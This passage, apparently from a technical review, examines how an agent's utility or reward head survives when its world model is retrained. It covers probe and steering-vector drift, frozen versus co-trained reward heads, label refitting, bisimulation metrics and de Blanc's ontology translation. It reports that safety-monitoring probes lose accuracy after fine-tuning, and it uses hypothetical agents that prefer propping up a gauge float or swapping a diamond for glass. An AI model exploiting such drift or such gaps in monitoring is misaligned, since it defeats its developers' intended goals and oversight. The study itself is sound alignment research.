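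The bound is informative only if ε is below 1/(2M), which is 0.25 for two latents and 0.0005 for a thousand. It was uninformative for the image classifiers that Nielsen and colleagues trained on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs. Two classifiers had almost the same test loss (1.19 and 1.18), but the correlation between their latents was only 0.55. In one, trucks lay between automobiles and ships, and in the other, between automobiles and horses. But their predictions were not close either (the KL divergence was about 1.1), so the pair shows only that equally good models can have different latents.

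The problem may be smaller in larger networks. On simple artificial tasks, wider networks ended up closer together by the stricter measure and had more similar latents. The theorem also does not cover every kind of training, as Klindt and colleagues' error bound for LeJEPA in Gaussian worlds shows.

### Probes and steering vectors on updated models

Several groups have measured how well frozen functions of a language model's latents work after the model is updated. Most of them tested probes, small classifiers that use a model's latents to detect, for example, a harmful request. A linear probe has the same form as a linear utility head, but it learns from yes-or-no labels, and no planner searches for states that score highly on it. So the results apply to utilities only by analogy.

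In *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, Duan (2026) trained linear probes on two models, Gemma-2-2B and Qwen2.5-7B, froze the probes, and tested them after twelve kinds of model update. Duan scored the probes by AUC, the probability that a probe ranks a random positive example above a random negative one, so the results show how well a ranking is preserved. Quantization, which compresses a model by storing its numbers less precisely, lowered the AUC by 0.05 or more in only 1.9% of cases. Fine-tuning with LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights, did so in 43% of cases, and LoRA on a quantized model did so in 54%. After each kind of fine-tuning, about one probe in seven had an AUC below 0.70, which Duan counts as unusable.

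The damage depended on what the probe detected. Probes that detect personal data had large performance drops in 57% of cases, compared with only 8% for probes that separate unsafe requests from harmless ones that resemble them. New probes that Duan trained on the updated latents recovered a median of 98% of the lost performance, so the models still represented the distinctions, but in directions that the old probes did not read. Mapping the new latents back to the old ones also repaired the old probes.

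Duan's 2,520 test cases provide less evidence than 2,520 independent cases would, because they come from two models and each probe appears in five versions trained on overlapping samples of the same data.

*Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models* (2026) confirms the contrast between fine-tuning and compression, but some details differ from Duan's results. Training Qwen2.5-7B on 256 examples of refusals lowered the performance of a frozen probe by 8.1 points, even though the probe used XSTest, the same set of safe and unsafe requests as Duan's most stable probes. LoRA on a compressed model did less damage than ordinary LoRA in this paper, but more in Duan's tests. A developer therefore cannot assume that a frozen probe will survive an update just because a similar probe survived a similar update.

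Steering vectors, which developers add to a model's latents to change its behaviour, give another indication of how well useful directions survive fine-tuning. *Small Vectors, Big Effects* (2025) reports results from training vectors to improve mathematics on one version of a model and adding them to another. On a base model, vectors trained on its instruction-tuned descendant gave 28–38% of the improvement that the base model's own vectors gave. Vectors trained on versions specialized in mathematics gave 32% in one model family and 74% in another. The directions had partly survived, but these figures measure gains in test performance, and a utility head that kept a third of its effect might still rank many outcomes wrongly.

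### Freezing more than the head

Freezing the whole encoder as well seems an obvious way to prevent drift, and *Dream to Remember* (2026) does this when training robots inside a world model. For each task, a small classifier learns from demonstrations to recognize latent states in which the robot has finished the task. Its output is the reward for imagined attempts, and both the classifier and the encoder stay frozen while the robot adapts.

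A frozen world model stops learning. In *Vision-Language Agents Can Learn in Their Own Latent Worlds* (2026), agents that kept updating their world model with new experience learned better policies than agents whose world model stayed frozen after its first training. Nijjer (2026) reports a more severe failure in *The World Model Remembers, the Actor Forgets*. An agent whose world model was frozen after one task never learned the next, because it practised only inside that model, which could simulate only the first task. Nijjer stopped that experiment after a single run.

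Nijjer also tried the opposite, freezing the actor (the part that chooses actions from the latents) while the world model learned a second task. In three runs, the agent's score on the first task fell from about 0.96 to 0, 0 and 0.07. This was no better than letting the actor keep training, which left scores of 0, 0.27 and 0.12. Like a utility head, the actor reads the latents, and freezing it did not keep it working as they drifted. These agents had no store of old experience to keep the first task's latents in place.

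In *Reward-Free Continual Adaptation for Resilient Space Robots*, Orsula, Olivares-Mendez and Martinez (2026) tested a frozen reward head. They trained Dreamer 3 agents in simulation to drive a rover, steer a spacecraft and turn a screw. Then they locked one of the rover's wheels, disabled three of the spacecraft's twelve thrusters and bent the screwdriver's mounting by 15°. Each agent adapted for an hour of simulated time without seeing any rewards. In its world model, it updated only the part that predicts how states follow one another, and kept the encoder, decoder and reward head frozen. It trained its policy on imagined trajectories, using the rewards that the frozen head predicted.

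Agents that did not adapt failed at all three tasks. Agents that adapted recovered quickly at first, but their performance then became erratic and declined, especially with the spacecraft and the screwdriver. Agents that could see the true rewards did consistently better.

Dreamer 3's latents can change even when its encoder is frozen. Part of its internal state is a running memory, which the transition model computes from earlier states and actions, and both the encoder and the reward head take this memory as input. When Orsula and colleagues retrained the transition model, the same observations could therefore lead to different latents, and the frozen head could score them differently. They suspect that this drift caused the decline, but they did not measure the drift. The agents may also have found states that the head had always scored too highly. Scoring a fixed set of recorded episodes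 with the frozen head throughout the hour would help distinguish the two explanations.

Another option is to let the encoder learn but penalize it for changing the old head's scores. The training loss then includes an extra term,

λ E[(U(e_new(x)) − U(e_old(x)))²],

where x ranges over stored observations, e_old and e_new are the two encoders, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. Engineers use a related method, backward-compatible training, in image search. It lets them compare latent vectors (often called embeddings) from a new encoder with those that an older encoder computed for millions of stored pictures, without processing every picture again.

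For a linear head on n latents, the penalty restricts drift in only one direction and leaves the other n − 1 free for learning. It preserves scores only on observations like the stored ones, and it also preserves the old model's mistakes. If the old encoder represented a tank with a propped-up float as full, the penalty pushes the new encoder to keep giving that tank a full tank's score, even after the model has learned to distinguish the two.

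### A co-trained head

Dreamer normally trains its reward head together with the rest of the world model, using a single loss that sums the errors in predicted observations and rewards. If the latents of a rewarded state change, the reward error grows, and training adjusts the head to reduce it. Reward labels therefore keep the utility stable at the states that have them.

Nothing fixes the utility function on states without reward labels. Suppose the tank's world model has a spare latent, s, which is zero in all the labelled recordings, and the head computes −(level − 60)² + cs. The reward error does not depend on c, so c keeps its random initial value. The developers then add winter recordings without reward labels. The model learns that a frozen tank does not drain, and starts to use s for ice, with s = 3 for a frozen tank. If c is 4, a frozen tank with 60 litres scores 12, which is more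 than any tank of liquid water can score, so the agent tries to freeze the tank. If c is −4, the agent avoids ice. The agent's preferences have changed, although the new recordings contained only facts about ice and every labelled state has kept its score.

New facts should change an agent's choices. If the tank agent learns that the tank loses a fifth of its water each hour rather than a tenth, it should predict 48 litres instead of 54 after an hour with the valve shut. The score for keeping the valve shut should then fall from −36 to −144. Many agents also have a value head, which estimates the total utility still to come from a state. Its estimates should change too, because they depend on how fast the tank drains. But the utility of a tank with 54 litres should stay at −36.

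Co-training makes changes in belief hard to separate from changes in preference, because one update can change both the predicted outcomes and their scores. If the agent switches plans, the switch alone doesn't show which change caused it. Developers can check by encoding the same stored observation with the old and new models and comparing the two utilities. The check works best where a label gives the right answer. The frozen tank has no label, and its old score came from a model that did not represent ice.

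Nijjer's main experiments show that a co-trained reward head can retain what it learned when it continues to train on its old labels. Dreamer 3 agents learned four small grid-world tasks in sequence, and a buffer kept all their earlier experience for further training. Nijjer measured the gap between the head's predicted reward at moments of success and at moments without reward. On the task that the agents always forgot how to do, the final gap was 0.99, 1.06 and 1.01 times its original size in the three runs. Nijjer had predicted that the head would forget some tasks, and reports that the prediction was wrong. On episodes recorded after the agent's skill had decayed, the gap was 0.87, compared with 0.90 on the original episodes, and the head predicted no false rewards for failures.

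The latents had drifted in the meantime. In a test on the forgotten task, the old action preferences no longer favoured the old actions when applied to newly encoded states. The co-trained reward head had adapted as the latents drifted.

This tests a real reward head, but the test is easy. The gap shows that the head still distinguishes success from everything else, but not whether it would preserve a ranking of partial successes. The world model was also small, with 17 million parameters.

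Nijjer then tested whether the preserved scores were good enough for the actor to relearn the lost skill. With the whole world model frozen, the actor practised in imagination and imitated the quarter of its attempts that the reward and value heads scored highest. It relearned the skill in all three runs without new experience. Dreamer's usual learning method, applied to the same imagined situations, failed in all three. So a utility can survive retraining even when the agent no longer acts on it.

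In a task with deadly lava, nearly all the imagined attempts ended before the 15-step planning horizon, but the first grading formula kept adding up predictions after the end, on latents that the model had never trained on. Its ranking of attempts was close to chance, and 10–38% of the attempts that the actor imitated ended in lava. Nijjer fixed this by counting only the steps that an attempt was likely to reach, and by ranking attempts that earned a reward in imagination above those that were only predicted to earn one.

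### Fitting a new head to stored labels

Developers can store labelled observations instead of relying on the old latents. After each update, they run the observations through the new encoder and fit a new head to the labels, much as a planner can re-encode a saved goal picture. However, many different heads fit the same labels.

Suppose the utility is the water level, and the developers have stored two labelled states: a tank holding 40 litres with a utility of 40, and a tank holding 60 litres with a utility of 60. The gauge is accurate in both states, so the error is zero and every head of the form level + c × error fits both labels. These heads assign different utilities to a tank that holds 36 litres and has a propped-up float that adds 24 to the reading.

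| c | Tank with 40 litres | Tank with 60 litres | 36 litres, float propped up |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 40 | 60 | 12 |
| 0 | 40 | 60 | 36 |
| 1 | 40 | 60 | 60 |
| 2 | 40 | 60 | 84 |

With c = 2, the agent would rather prop up the float than fill the tank.

Developers often choose among such heads by taking the one with the smallest weights. On the latents (level, error), this gives c = 0, which is correct. But another training run might store (level + error, error), as in the earlier re-encoding example. The smallest weights that fit the labels then use only the first latent, which is the gauge reading, so c = 1. The two models make identical predictions, and the developers used the same labels and fitting rule, yet only the first agent gives a full tank a higher score than a propped-up float.

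Rotations do not cause this problem, because they leave the size of the weights unchanged. If training determines the latents up to a rotation, choosing the smallest weights that fit the labels gives the same scores after every run, however few labels there are, though those scores may still be wrong. In other cases, the developers need better labels. Labelling the propped-up float with its true level of 36 would force c = 0 in either encoding, while a hundred more labels from tanks with accurate gauges would not help.

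In *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) found the same dependence in reward models, which learn from human preferences to score a language model's answers. Developers usually build a reward model from an existing language model, so it starts with that model's latents. Christian and colleagues compared ten leading reward models built on either Llama or Gemma, two families of language models, by having each score single-word answers to prompts such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" The Llama-based models ranked words about individual achievement, such as "success", higher than the Gemma-based models did, and words about relationships, such as "love", lower. The difference was medium-sized (Cohen's d of 0.40–0.43).

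These reward models had different developers and training data, which could have explained the difference. So Christian and colleagues trained their own reward models on both families, using the same preference data and settings. The difference appeared again and persisted. They also found it in the probabilities that the underlying language models assigned to the same words before any reward training.

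This experiment tests complete reward models, so it is directly relevant to re-fitting. But replacing Llama with Gemma is a much bigger change than training one model further, and the preference data may include few answers like the one-word answers tested here. A routine update would probably change the re-fitted utility less.

*RewardBench 2* (2025) reports a related bias. Reward models scored eight language models' answers to 977 prompts, and tended to rank their own base model's answers slightly higher than other reward models did. The pattern remained after accounting for the preference data each reward model was trained on. Re-fitting a reward model on a new base model may therefore shift its preferences towards the new model's style of answer.

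### Attaching the goal by specification

A description of the goal can replace labelled examples. Hibbard proposed this in *Model-based Utility Functions* (2011) for agents that learn their environment model from their observations and actions. Because the model does not exist yet, the programmer describes the valued objects instead of referring directly to the model's states. The agent then searches its learned model for structures that match the description.

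Hibbard points out in *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) that the utility must be a function of the entire history, because the agent infers its model from everything it has observed and done. The agent evaluates this function again at every step, so new evidence can change the scores of past states. If the tank agent discovers on Friday that something has propped up the float since Monday, it lowers its scores for the whole week.

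For the tank, the specification might require a quantity that falls by a tenth each hour with the valve shut, and that ends the hour 24 higher if the valve is open than if it is shut. In the original model, the level meets both conditions but the gauge error does not. Suppose a retrained model represents two chambers, each of which loses a tenth of its water every hour and receives half of the inflow. Both chambers and their total satisfy the first condition, but only the total gains 24 from an open valve, so the agent correctly attaches its utility to the total.

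The match fails if the new model shows that one chamber loses 5% an hour and the other 15%. With 30 litres in each, the total falls by a tenth in an hour, but with 50 litres in the slower chamber and 10 in the faster one, it falls by only 4 litres, or about 7%. Neither chamber satisfies the specification, and neither does the total. Hibbard accepts that an agent fails if nothing matches its specification, unless it keeps searching its environment and finds a match.

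The programmer could loosen the specification in advance, for example by accepting any quantity that falls 5% to 15% an hour with the valve shut and rises when the valve opens. The total would then match again, but so would the amount in each chamber alone, and an agent that attached its utility to one chamber would ignore the water in the other.

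## Matching states by their behaviour: bisimulation

Hibbard's specification identifies the valued quantity in a new model by its behaviour, but a programmer has to describe that behaviour. Bisimulation, a relation from theoretical computer science, compares the behaviour of whole states and needs no such description. Two states are bisimilar if they give the same observation and each action leads from both, with the same probabilities, to bisimilar states.

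### Grouping states step by step

The definition refers to itself, but for a model with finitely many states a simple procedure finds the bisimilar ones:

1. Put all states with the same observation into one group.
2. Split any group whose states differ in how likely some action is to lead to some group.
3. Repeat step 2 until no group splits.

States that end up in the same group are bisimilar. Dean and Givan's *Model Minimization in Markov Decision Processes* (1997) gives an algorithm of this kind that can start from any grouping and makes only the necessary splits.

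For example, suppose we replace the tank's gauge with a lamp that is red when the tank is empty and green otherwise. The model has two states for a full tank because it also records whether the last water came from a river or a well.

| State | Lamp | After an hour's wait | After filling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Empty | red | Empty | Full: 50% river, 50% well |
| Half full | green | Empty | Full: 50% river, 50% well |
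| Full, river water | green | Half full | Full: 90% river, 10% well |
| Full, well water | green | Half full | Full: 50% river, 50% well |

Step 1 puts the empty tank in one group and the other three states in another. After waiting, the lamp is red if the tank was half full and green if it was full, so the half-full tank gets its own group. The two full states stay together because filling is certain to lead from either one to the "full" group. Their chances of river water after filling differ, but only the total probability of reaching each group counts.

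To compare two models with the same actions and observations, developers can pool their states and run the same procedure. If every final group contains states from both models, the models have the same behaviour. Suppose also that the old utility is constant on each group. Each new state s′ then takes the score of the old states in its group:

U′(s′) = U(s) for any old state s that is bisimilar to s′.

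This is the only new utility that gives bisimilar states in the two models the same score. It also preserves the agent's plans, because any sequence of actions started from bisimilar states reaches each group with the same probabilities, and so has the same expected total utility.

The procedure uses only observations, actions and probabilities, so the names and coordinates of the states make no difference. If a re-encoding moves a latent state from z to f(z), then z and f(z) are bisimilar. In principle, developers could therefore correct the quarter turn that reversed an agent's ranking without knowing the angle. De Blanc also requires that labels be irrelevant, and relaxes bisimulation for models that match only approximately. The matching works just as well if the new tank model stops recording where the water came from, but a utility that prefers river water would be lost because it assigns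 different values to states in the "full" group.

Two models can make the same predictions without being bisimilar. Suppose a coin lies under a cup. In the old model, lifting the cup produces heads or tails at random. In the new model, the coin has already landed, and the agent gives each side a probability of one half. Both models predict the same observations. But lifting the cup leads to heads with probability 0.5 from the old model's single "covered" state, and with probability 1 or 0 from the new model's two covered states, so the old state has no bisimilar partner. *Equivalence Relations in Fully and Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* (Castro, Panangaden and Precup, 2009) compares bisimulation with the weaker requirement of equal predictions, and shows that the relationship between the two depends on how much of the state the agent can observe.

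### Adding rewards and measuring distance

In reinforcement learning, researchers usually define bisimulation on a Markov decision process, a model in which the agent sees the state directly and earns a reward R(s, a) for taking action a in state s. The procedure then starts by grouping states that have the same reward for every action. The states s and t are bisimilar if, for every action a and every final group G,

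R(s, a) = R(t, a) and P(G | s, a) = P(G | t, a).

Ferns, Panangaden and Precup (2004), in *Metrics for Finite Markov Decision Processes*, point out that this test is too strict for models estimated from data. Suppose state v earns a reward and state u never does. If s leads to v with probability 0.50 and t with probability 0.51, and both lead to u otherwise, then s and t are not bisimilar, however small the reward. Ferns and colleagues therefore replace the yes-or-no test with a distance:

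d(s, t) = maxₐ [ |R(s, a) − R(t, a)| + γ W(P(·|s, a), P(·|t, a)) ].

Here γ is the discount factor, by which the agent multiplies rewards for each step of delay. W is the transport distance between two distributions over next states. Moving a probability p from one state to another adds p times the distance between them, and W is the smallest total that turns one distribution into the other. In the example, 0.01 of probability has to move from u to v. If u and v are 1 apart, s and t earn the same immediate reward, and γ is 0.9, then d(s, t) = 0.9 × 0.01 = 0.009.

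The distance appears on both sides of the formula, so the computation starts with zero for every pair of states and applies the formula repeatedly. Ferns and colleagues prove that the results converge and that the final distance is zero exactly when two states are bisimilar.

Suppose one state earns 0.5 at every step, another earns 0.6, and each state always leads back to itself. With γ = 0.9, the computed distance is 0.1 after one round, 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.19 after two, and 0.271 after three. It approaches 0.1/(1 − 0.9) = 1. The optimal value V* of a state is the expected discounted total of its rewards when the agent acts as well as possible. The two states have values of 5 and 6, so their values also differ by 1. In general,

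|V*(s) − V*(t)| ≤ d(s, t),

and this example reaches the limit. (Ferns and colleagues multiply the reward difference by 1 − γ, which gives a distance of 0.1 here, and their bound then applies to a tenth of the value gap.)

Two states can be far apart and still have the same value. Suppose the discount factor is 0.9, and one state earns 0.9 now and nothing later, while another earns nothing now and 1 at the next step. Both have a value of 0.9, but the distance between them is 0.9 + 0.9 × 1 = 1.8. The distance also limits how much the immediate rewards of two states can differ, which helps when the aim is to preserve the utility function and not just the total value.

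*A Generalized Bisimulation Metric of State Similarity between Markov Decision Processes* (Tao, Xu and You, 2025) applies the formula to a state s from one model and a state s′ from another, using each state's reward and transition probabilities from its own model. It proves the same bound on the difference between their optimal values.

They also study an agent that carries its old policy into a new model. In each new state, the agent looks up a corresponding old state and does what the old policy would do there. If the old policy was optimal, the agent loses at most 2/(1 − γ) times the largest distance between a new state and its counterpart. With γ = 0.9, a largest distance of 0.01 limits the loss to 0.2. The bound held in every test on random models with 20 states and five actions, while an earlier measure of similarity between models failed to bound the loss.

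### The new model has no rewards yet

The distance between two models depends on the rewards in both. Tao and colleagues can compute it because their models come with rewards. A developer who wants to carry a utility function over to a new model has no rewards for that model, since the translation is supposed to supply them. The matching is therefore circular, because the developer has to match the states to find the new utility function but needs that function to match them.

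A developer who guesses a utility for the new model cannot use the metric's distances to tell whether the guess is right. Suppose the old model has a state A with utility 1 and a state B with utility 0, and no action ever changes the state. The new model has states X and Y, and no action changes the state there either. If the developer gives X utility 1 and Y utility 0, A matches X and B matches Y, both at a distance of zero. If the developer swaps the two utilities, A matches Y and B matches X, also at a distance of zero.

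Observations would settle which states match if, for example, A and X came with a red lamp and B and Y with a green one. Stored reward labels would also settle it for the states that have them, but the other matches would remain undetermined, as when developers fit a new head to too few labels.

### A diamond that nobody ever sees

Developers can avoid the circularity by leaving rewards out and grouping states by observations, as in the lamp example. But this merges states that differ only in something the agent can never observe.

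Suppose a sealed vault holds either a diamond or a piece of glass. The utility is 1 for the diamond and 0 for the glass. Both states give the same observation, a closed door, and every action leads back to a closed door, so the procedure starts with both states in one group and never splits it. The new model may have its own states for the diamond and the glass, but bisimulation gives no reason to match the old diamond with the new diamond instead of the new glass. The old utility differs between the two states in the group, so it does not carry over.

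This can change what the agent does. For example, the agent might gain an action that replaces the diamond with glass through the back wall without leaving a trace. The two states would still form one group, because the door looks the same afterwards. The old agent would refuse to use this action, but an agent whose new utility gives both states the same score would use it for any gain elsewhere, however small. Wentworth's example of someone who cares about strangers they will never meet has the same structure.

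The procedure does separate the two states if the model includes an action that opens the vault and the agent can tell diamond from glass by sight, because opening the vault then leads to different observations. Bisimulation compares states under every action in the model, even those the agent never takes, so the agent never has to open the vault. But the model must correctly predict what opening it would reveal, and it can hardly learn this from recordings in which every vault stays shut.

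### Training an encoder to match the distances

The exact metric takes too much computation for modern world models. The running time of Ferns and colleagues' algorithm grows slightly faster than the fourth power of the number of states, so ten times as many states take more than 10,000 times as long. Models with continuous latents have infinitely many states. *Metrics for Markov Decision Processes with Infinite State Spaces*, by the same researchers, extends the definition to such models, but developers still need a way to approximate the distances.

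Zhang, McAllister and colleagues (2020), in *Learning Invariant Representations for Reinforcement Learning without Reconstruction*, introduced a method called Deep Bisimulation for Control, which trains an encoder so that distances between latents approximate bisimulation distances. The method draws pairs of recorded steps, i and j, and minimizes

( ‖zᵢ − zⱼ‖₁ − |rᵢ − rⱼ| − γ W₂(P̂(·|zᵢ, aᵢ), P̂(·|zⱼ, aⱼ)) )².

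The distance between the latents zᵢ and zⱼ should equal the difference in rewards plus the discounted difference in predicted next latents. The learned transition model P̂ predicts a Gaussian distribution, and W₂ is a version of the transport distance that has a simple formula for Gaussians. The loss also drops the maximum over actions and compares states only under the actions that the agent took. This loss would therefore not help an agent separate diamond from glass if the agent never opens the vault, even if it could.

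Deep Bisimulation for Control worked well when much of the image was irrelevant to the reward. In simulated control tasks, it did substantially better than the alternatives when natural videos filled the background, but a method that reconstructs the image generally did best when the background was plain. In a highway simulator, its agent drove 179 metres on average, compared with 123 metres for an agent that learned directly from pixels.

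An encoder that ignores what is irrelevant to one reward also discards information that another utility would need. In the highway experiment, Zhang, McAllister and colleagues found that the encoder represented dark walls, bright cars and trucks beside the car in much the same way. They count this as a success, because the type of obstacle makes no difference to their reward. But if the encoder merged these states completely, no utility head on its latents could rank hitting a wall above hitting a car with people in it. Re-fitting the head could not recover the distinction, because the latents of every stored observation would lack it too.

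They prove that the latents contain information about every factor that influences the old reward, now or later, and so can also support a new reward that depends only on some of those factors. An encoder trained for walking should work for running, since both depend on forward speed, but not for picking up objects, which the walking reward ignores. Their experiments confirm the prediction of successful transfer, as agents learned to stand and to run using a fixed encoder trained for walking.

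The theorem is too strong if the distances compare states only under the agent's own actions. Suppose a robot earns more reward the closer it is to the middle of a corridor, and always walks towards the middle. Its future rewards are then the same whether it starts three metres to the left of the middle or three metres to the right, so the distance between those two states is zero and a perfect encoder gives them the same latents. A new utility for standing at the right-hand end depends only on position, as the old reward did, but no head could compute it from these latents. In practice, the encoder might well give the two sides different latents, because Zhang, McAllister and colleagues also train it to predict the value of each action, and a step to the left is good on the right side and bad on the left.

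### World models trained with bisimulation in 2025 and 2026

No method from these two years appears to use bisimulation to carry a reward from one learned world model to another. Most use it to try to improve the latents of a single model. *Revisiting Bisimulation Metric for Robust Representations in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) argues that the usual learned metric fails to separate some states that differ, and that it ignores how the relative importance of rewards and next states varies during training. Existing methods performed better with a refined metric. *Task-Aware Exploration via a Predictive Bisimulation Metric* (2026) also uses distances that include rewards, so the circularity would arise there too if somebody replaced the model.

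In *JEPA-Bisim*, Toso, Shadunts and colleagues (2026) start from DINO-WM, a world model that plans using features from a frozen image encoder, and add a second encoder that compresses those features. The training loss pushes the distance between two latents towards γ times the distance between their predicted successors. They omit the reward term because rewards would tie the model to one task.

On its own, this condition has only one solution, in which every state has the same latents. If D is the largest distance between any two latents and γ is 0.9, then D can be at most 0.9D, so D must be zero. The lamp example avoids this because its procedure starts by separating different observations. Toso and colleagues prevent the collapse by adding a term that spreads the latents out, and they train the encoder together with a predictor of the next latents. The distinctions that remain in the latents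 therefore depend on the spreading term and the prediction loss as well as on bisimulation.

The added encoder made planning less sensitive to the background. In a maze task, changes to the background and moving distractors reduced DINO-WM's success rate by an average of 21.5%, while JEPA-Bisim's rose by 3.1%. Each test used only 50 pairs of start and goal, so the small rise may be due to chance. In an object-pushing task with only 1,000 training samples, DINO-WM's success rate fell by an average of 47.6% and JEPA-Bisim's by 7.8%. Without these changes, JEPA-Bisim succeeded less often than DINO-WM on this task (36% compared with 48%).

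Like LeWorldModel, JEPA-Bisim plans towards an encoded goal image, so after retraining, the new encoder determines which parts of the image affect the distance to the goal. If the goal differs from the current scene only in the colour of a wall, an ideal bisimulation encoder gives both scenes the same latents. The distance to the goal is already zero, so the agent has no reason to paint the wall.

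*BIFROST* (2026) comes closer to matching two models because it applies bisimulation to latents from both a simulator and the real world. But it trains on paired data from both domains together, whereas a developer replacing a world model starts with an old model that is already trained. *R3L* (Ricciardi, Maiorca and colleagues, 2024) reuses a controller with an encoder from a separate training run, but connects them through shared observations rather than bisimulation.

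A designer can also stop an encoder from discarding what a later utility needs by deciding in advance which variables it must keep. *Towards Zero-Shot Task Transfer with Neurosymbolic World Models* (Tamassia, De Smet and Marra, 2026) trains a world model whose predicted reward depends only on a set of symbolic variables within the latent state. The rest of the latent state can help reconstruct observations without affecting the predicted reward. The model can then adapt to a new reward function on the same symbols without further experience of the environment. A symbol for what is in the vault would let a programmer write the diamond utility directly, but if nobody ever opens a vault, the encoder cannot learn from observations when to set that symbol to "diamond".

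## De Blanc's translation between an old and a new ontology

Bisimulation pairs up the states of two models only if the models behave identically, but an agent usually adopts a new model because its predictions differ from the old one's. De Blanc's 2011 procedure searches for the closest approximation to a bisimulation between the two models, then assigns each new state a utility based on the old states it resembles. He tested it on one small example, a corridor that turns out to be longer than the agent thought.

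### Models as matrices

De Blanc works with finite state models, which have a finite number of hidden states. At each time step the agent acts, the model moves to a new state, and the agent gets a reading. The new state depends on the action and the previous state, while the reading depends only on the new state. Both the new state and the reading can be partly random.

Two kinds of matrix describe such a model completely. For each action x, the transition matrix Tˣ has one column per state, listing the probabilities of the next state. The output matrix A also has one column per state, listing the probabilities of the readings. Subscripts 0 and 1 mark the old and new models. Both models must have the same actions and readings, which de Blanc treats as fixed by the agent's body.

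The translation map φ takes a state of the new model and returns probabilities for the states of the old one. With n₀ old states and n₁ new ones, φ is a matrix with n₀ rows and n₁ columns, and each column adds up to 1. The new utility function is U∘φ, which means applying φ first and then taking the expected value of U:

U′(s′) = Σ φ(s | s′) U(s), summed over the old states s.

For example, if φ maps a new state to an old state worth 10 with probability 0.7 and to one worth 0 with probability 0.3, the new state has a utility of 7.

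De Blanc sets three requirements for φ:

1. It should depend only on the structure of the two models, not on how anyone has labelled their states.
2. If the models are isomorphic, meaning identical except for the labels, φ should pair up their states exactly.
3. If the models are nearly isomorphic, φ should nearly do so.

De Blanc admits the second requirement looks pointless, since an agent has no reason to switch to an identical model, but he includes it as a special case of the third. He expects the third to matter in practice because both models describe the same reality and should resemble each other.

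### What the search minimizes

To measure how close φ is to an isomorphism, de Blanc adds a second map, φ⁻¹, from old states to new ones. Despite the notation, it need not be a true inverse of φ. Each model can then simulate the other. To predict what action x does in the new model, the agent can translate a new state into the old model with φ, apply T₀ˣ, and translate the result back with φ⁻¹. The combined matrix φ⁻¹T₀ˣφ should be close to T₁ˣ, and likewise φT₁ˣφ⁻¹ should be close to T₀ˣ.

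De Blanc measures closeness by the Kullback–Leibler divergence,

D(p‖q) = Σ pᵢ ln(pᵢ/qᵢ),

where p is the true distribution and q is the simulated one. For two matrices, he adds up the divergences of their columns. If a state is certain to follow, the divergence is simply −ln q, where q is the probability that the simulation gives to that state. The cost is 0.69 nats (the unit for natural logarithms) when q is a half, 4.6 when it is one in a hundred, and infinite when it is zero.

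The search then looks for the φ and φ⁻¹ that minimize

Σₓ D(T₁ˣ ‖ φ⁻¹T₀ˣφ) + D(A₁ ‖ A₀φ) + Σₓ D(T₀ˣ ‖ φT₁ˣφ⁻¹) + D(A₀ ‖ A₁φ⁻¹).

In the two sensor terms, the formula above has A₀φ and A₁φ⁻¹ where de Blanc prints φ⁻¹A₀φ and φA₁φ⁻¹. The printed terms can't be computed, because φ⁻¹ can translate only states and A₀φ is a table of probabilities for readings. In the corridor example, φ⁻¹A₀φ would require multiplying a 5 × 4 matrix by a 3 × 5 one. The version above follows de Blanc's text, which says that A₀φ should be close to A₁ and A₁φ⁻¹ close to A₀.

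De Blanc minimizes the objective function by hill-climbing. His program starts with random values for both maps and improves them in small steps until no small step helps. The result may be only a local optimum, a pair of maps that is better than its neighbours but not the best overall. The new utility function uses only φ, so the agent can discard φ⁻¹ after the search.

### A corridor with five cells

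At first, the agent believes its corridor has four cells. It can move left or right, and moving into the wall at either end leaves it where it is. Its sensor reports the left end, the right end or neither. The goal is to stand at the right end, so U = (0, 0, 0, 1). The agent then discovers that the corridor has five cells.

De Blanc's intuition is that the agent should still go to the right end. At a stretch, he would accept the cell next to it, since the corridor is longer than expected. His program found several local optima, and the best result from ten runs had this φ:

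| | New cell 1 | New cell 2 | New cell 3 | New cell 4 | New cell 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old cell 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Old cell 2 | 0 | 1 | 0.503 | 0 | 0 |
| Old cell 3 | 0 | 0 | 0.496 | 1 | 0 |
| Old cell 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The second map, φ⁻¹, was:

| | Old cell 1 | Old cell 2 | Old cell 3 | Old cell 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New cell 1 | 1 | 0.014 | 0.001 | 0 |
| New cell 2 | 0 | 0.715 | 0 | 0 |
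| New cell 3 | 0 | 0.270 | 0.283 | 0 |
| New cell 4 | 0 | 0 | 0.715 | 0 |
| New cell 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The new utility function is the bottom row of φ, (0, 0, 0, 0, 1), so the agent goes to the right end, as de Blanc hoped.

The middle cell has no counterpart in the old model, and φ splits it almost evenly between old cells 2 and 3 because of the logarithm in the cost. If φ translated the middle cell entirely as old cell 2, a move to the left would end at old cell 1, which φ⁻¹ translates as new cell 1 with certainty. But the agent arrives in new cell 2, which would then have probability zero, and the logarithm would make the cost infinite. Translating the middle cell entirely as old cell 3 fails in the same way when the agent moves right.

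The cost of simulating a move to the right in the new model shows how well the maps work for each cell:

| Start | Translated into the old model | After moving right there | True next cell | Its simulated probability | Cost (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New cell 1 | Old 1 | Old 2 | New cell 2 | 0.715 | 0.34 |
| New cell 2 | Old 2 | Old 3 | New cell 3 | 0.283 | 1.26 |
| New cell 3 | Old 2 or 3 | Old 3 or 4 | New cell 4 | 0.360 | 1.02 |
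| New cell 4 | Old 3 | Old 4 | New cell 5 | 1 | 0 |
| New cell 5 | Old 4 | Old 4 | New cell 5 | 1 | 0 |

In the third row, for example, the move leads to old cell 3 with probability 0.503, and φ⁻¹ maps old cell 3 to new cell 4 with probability 0.715, which gives 0.503 × 0.715 = 0.360. The simulation is perfect near the right-hand wall and poor in the middle.

These five terms add up to 2.62 nats. Moves to the left add 2.68, simulating the old corridor with the new one adds 1.56, and the sensor terms add about 0.02, for a total of roughly 6.9. The search stopped before this total reached even a local minimum. In the printed maps, φ⁻¹ still translates old cell 2 as the left end with probability 0.014, and moving that probability to the middle cell would lower the total by about 0.07.

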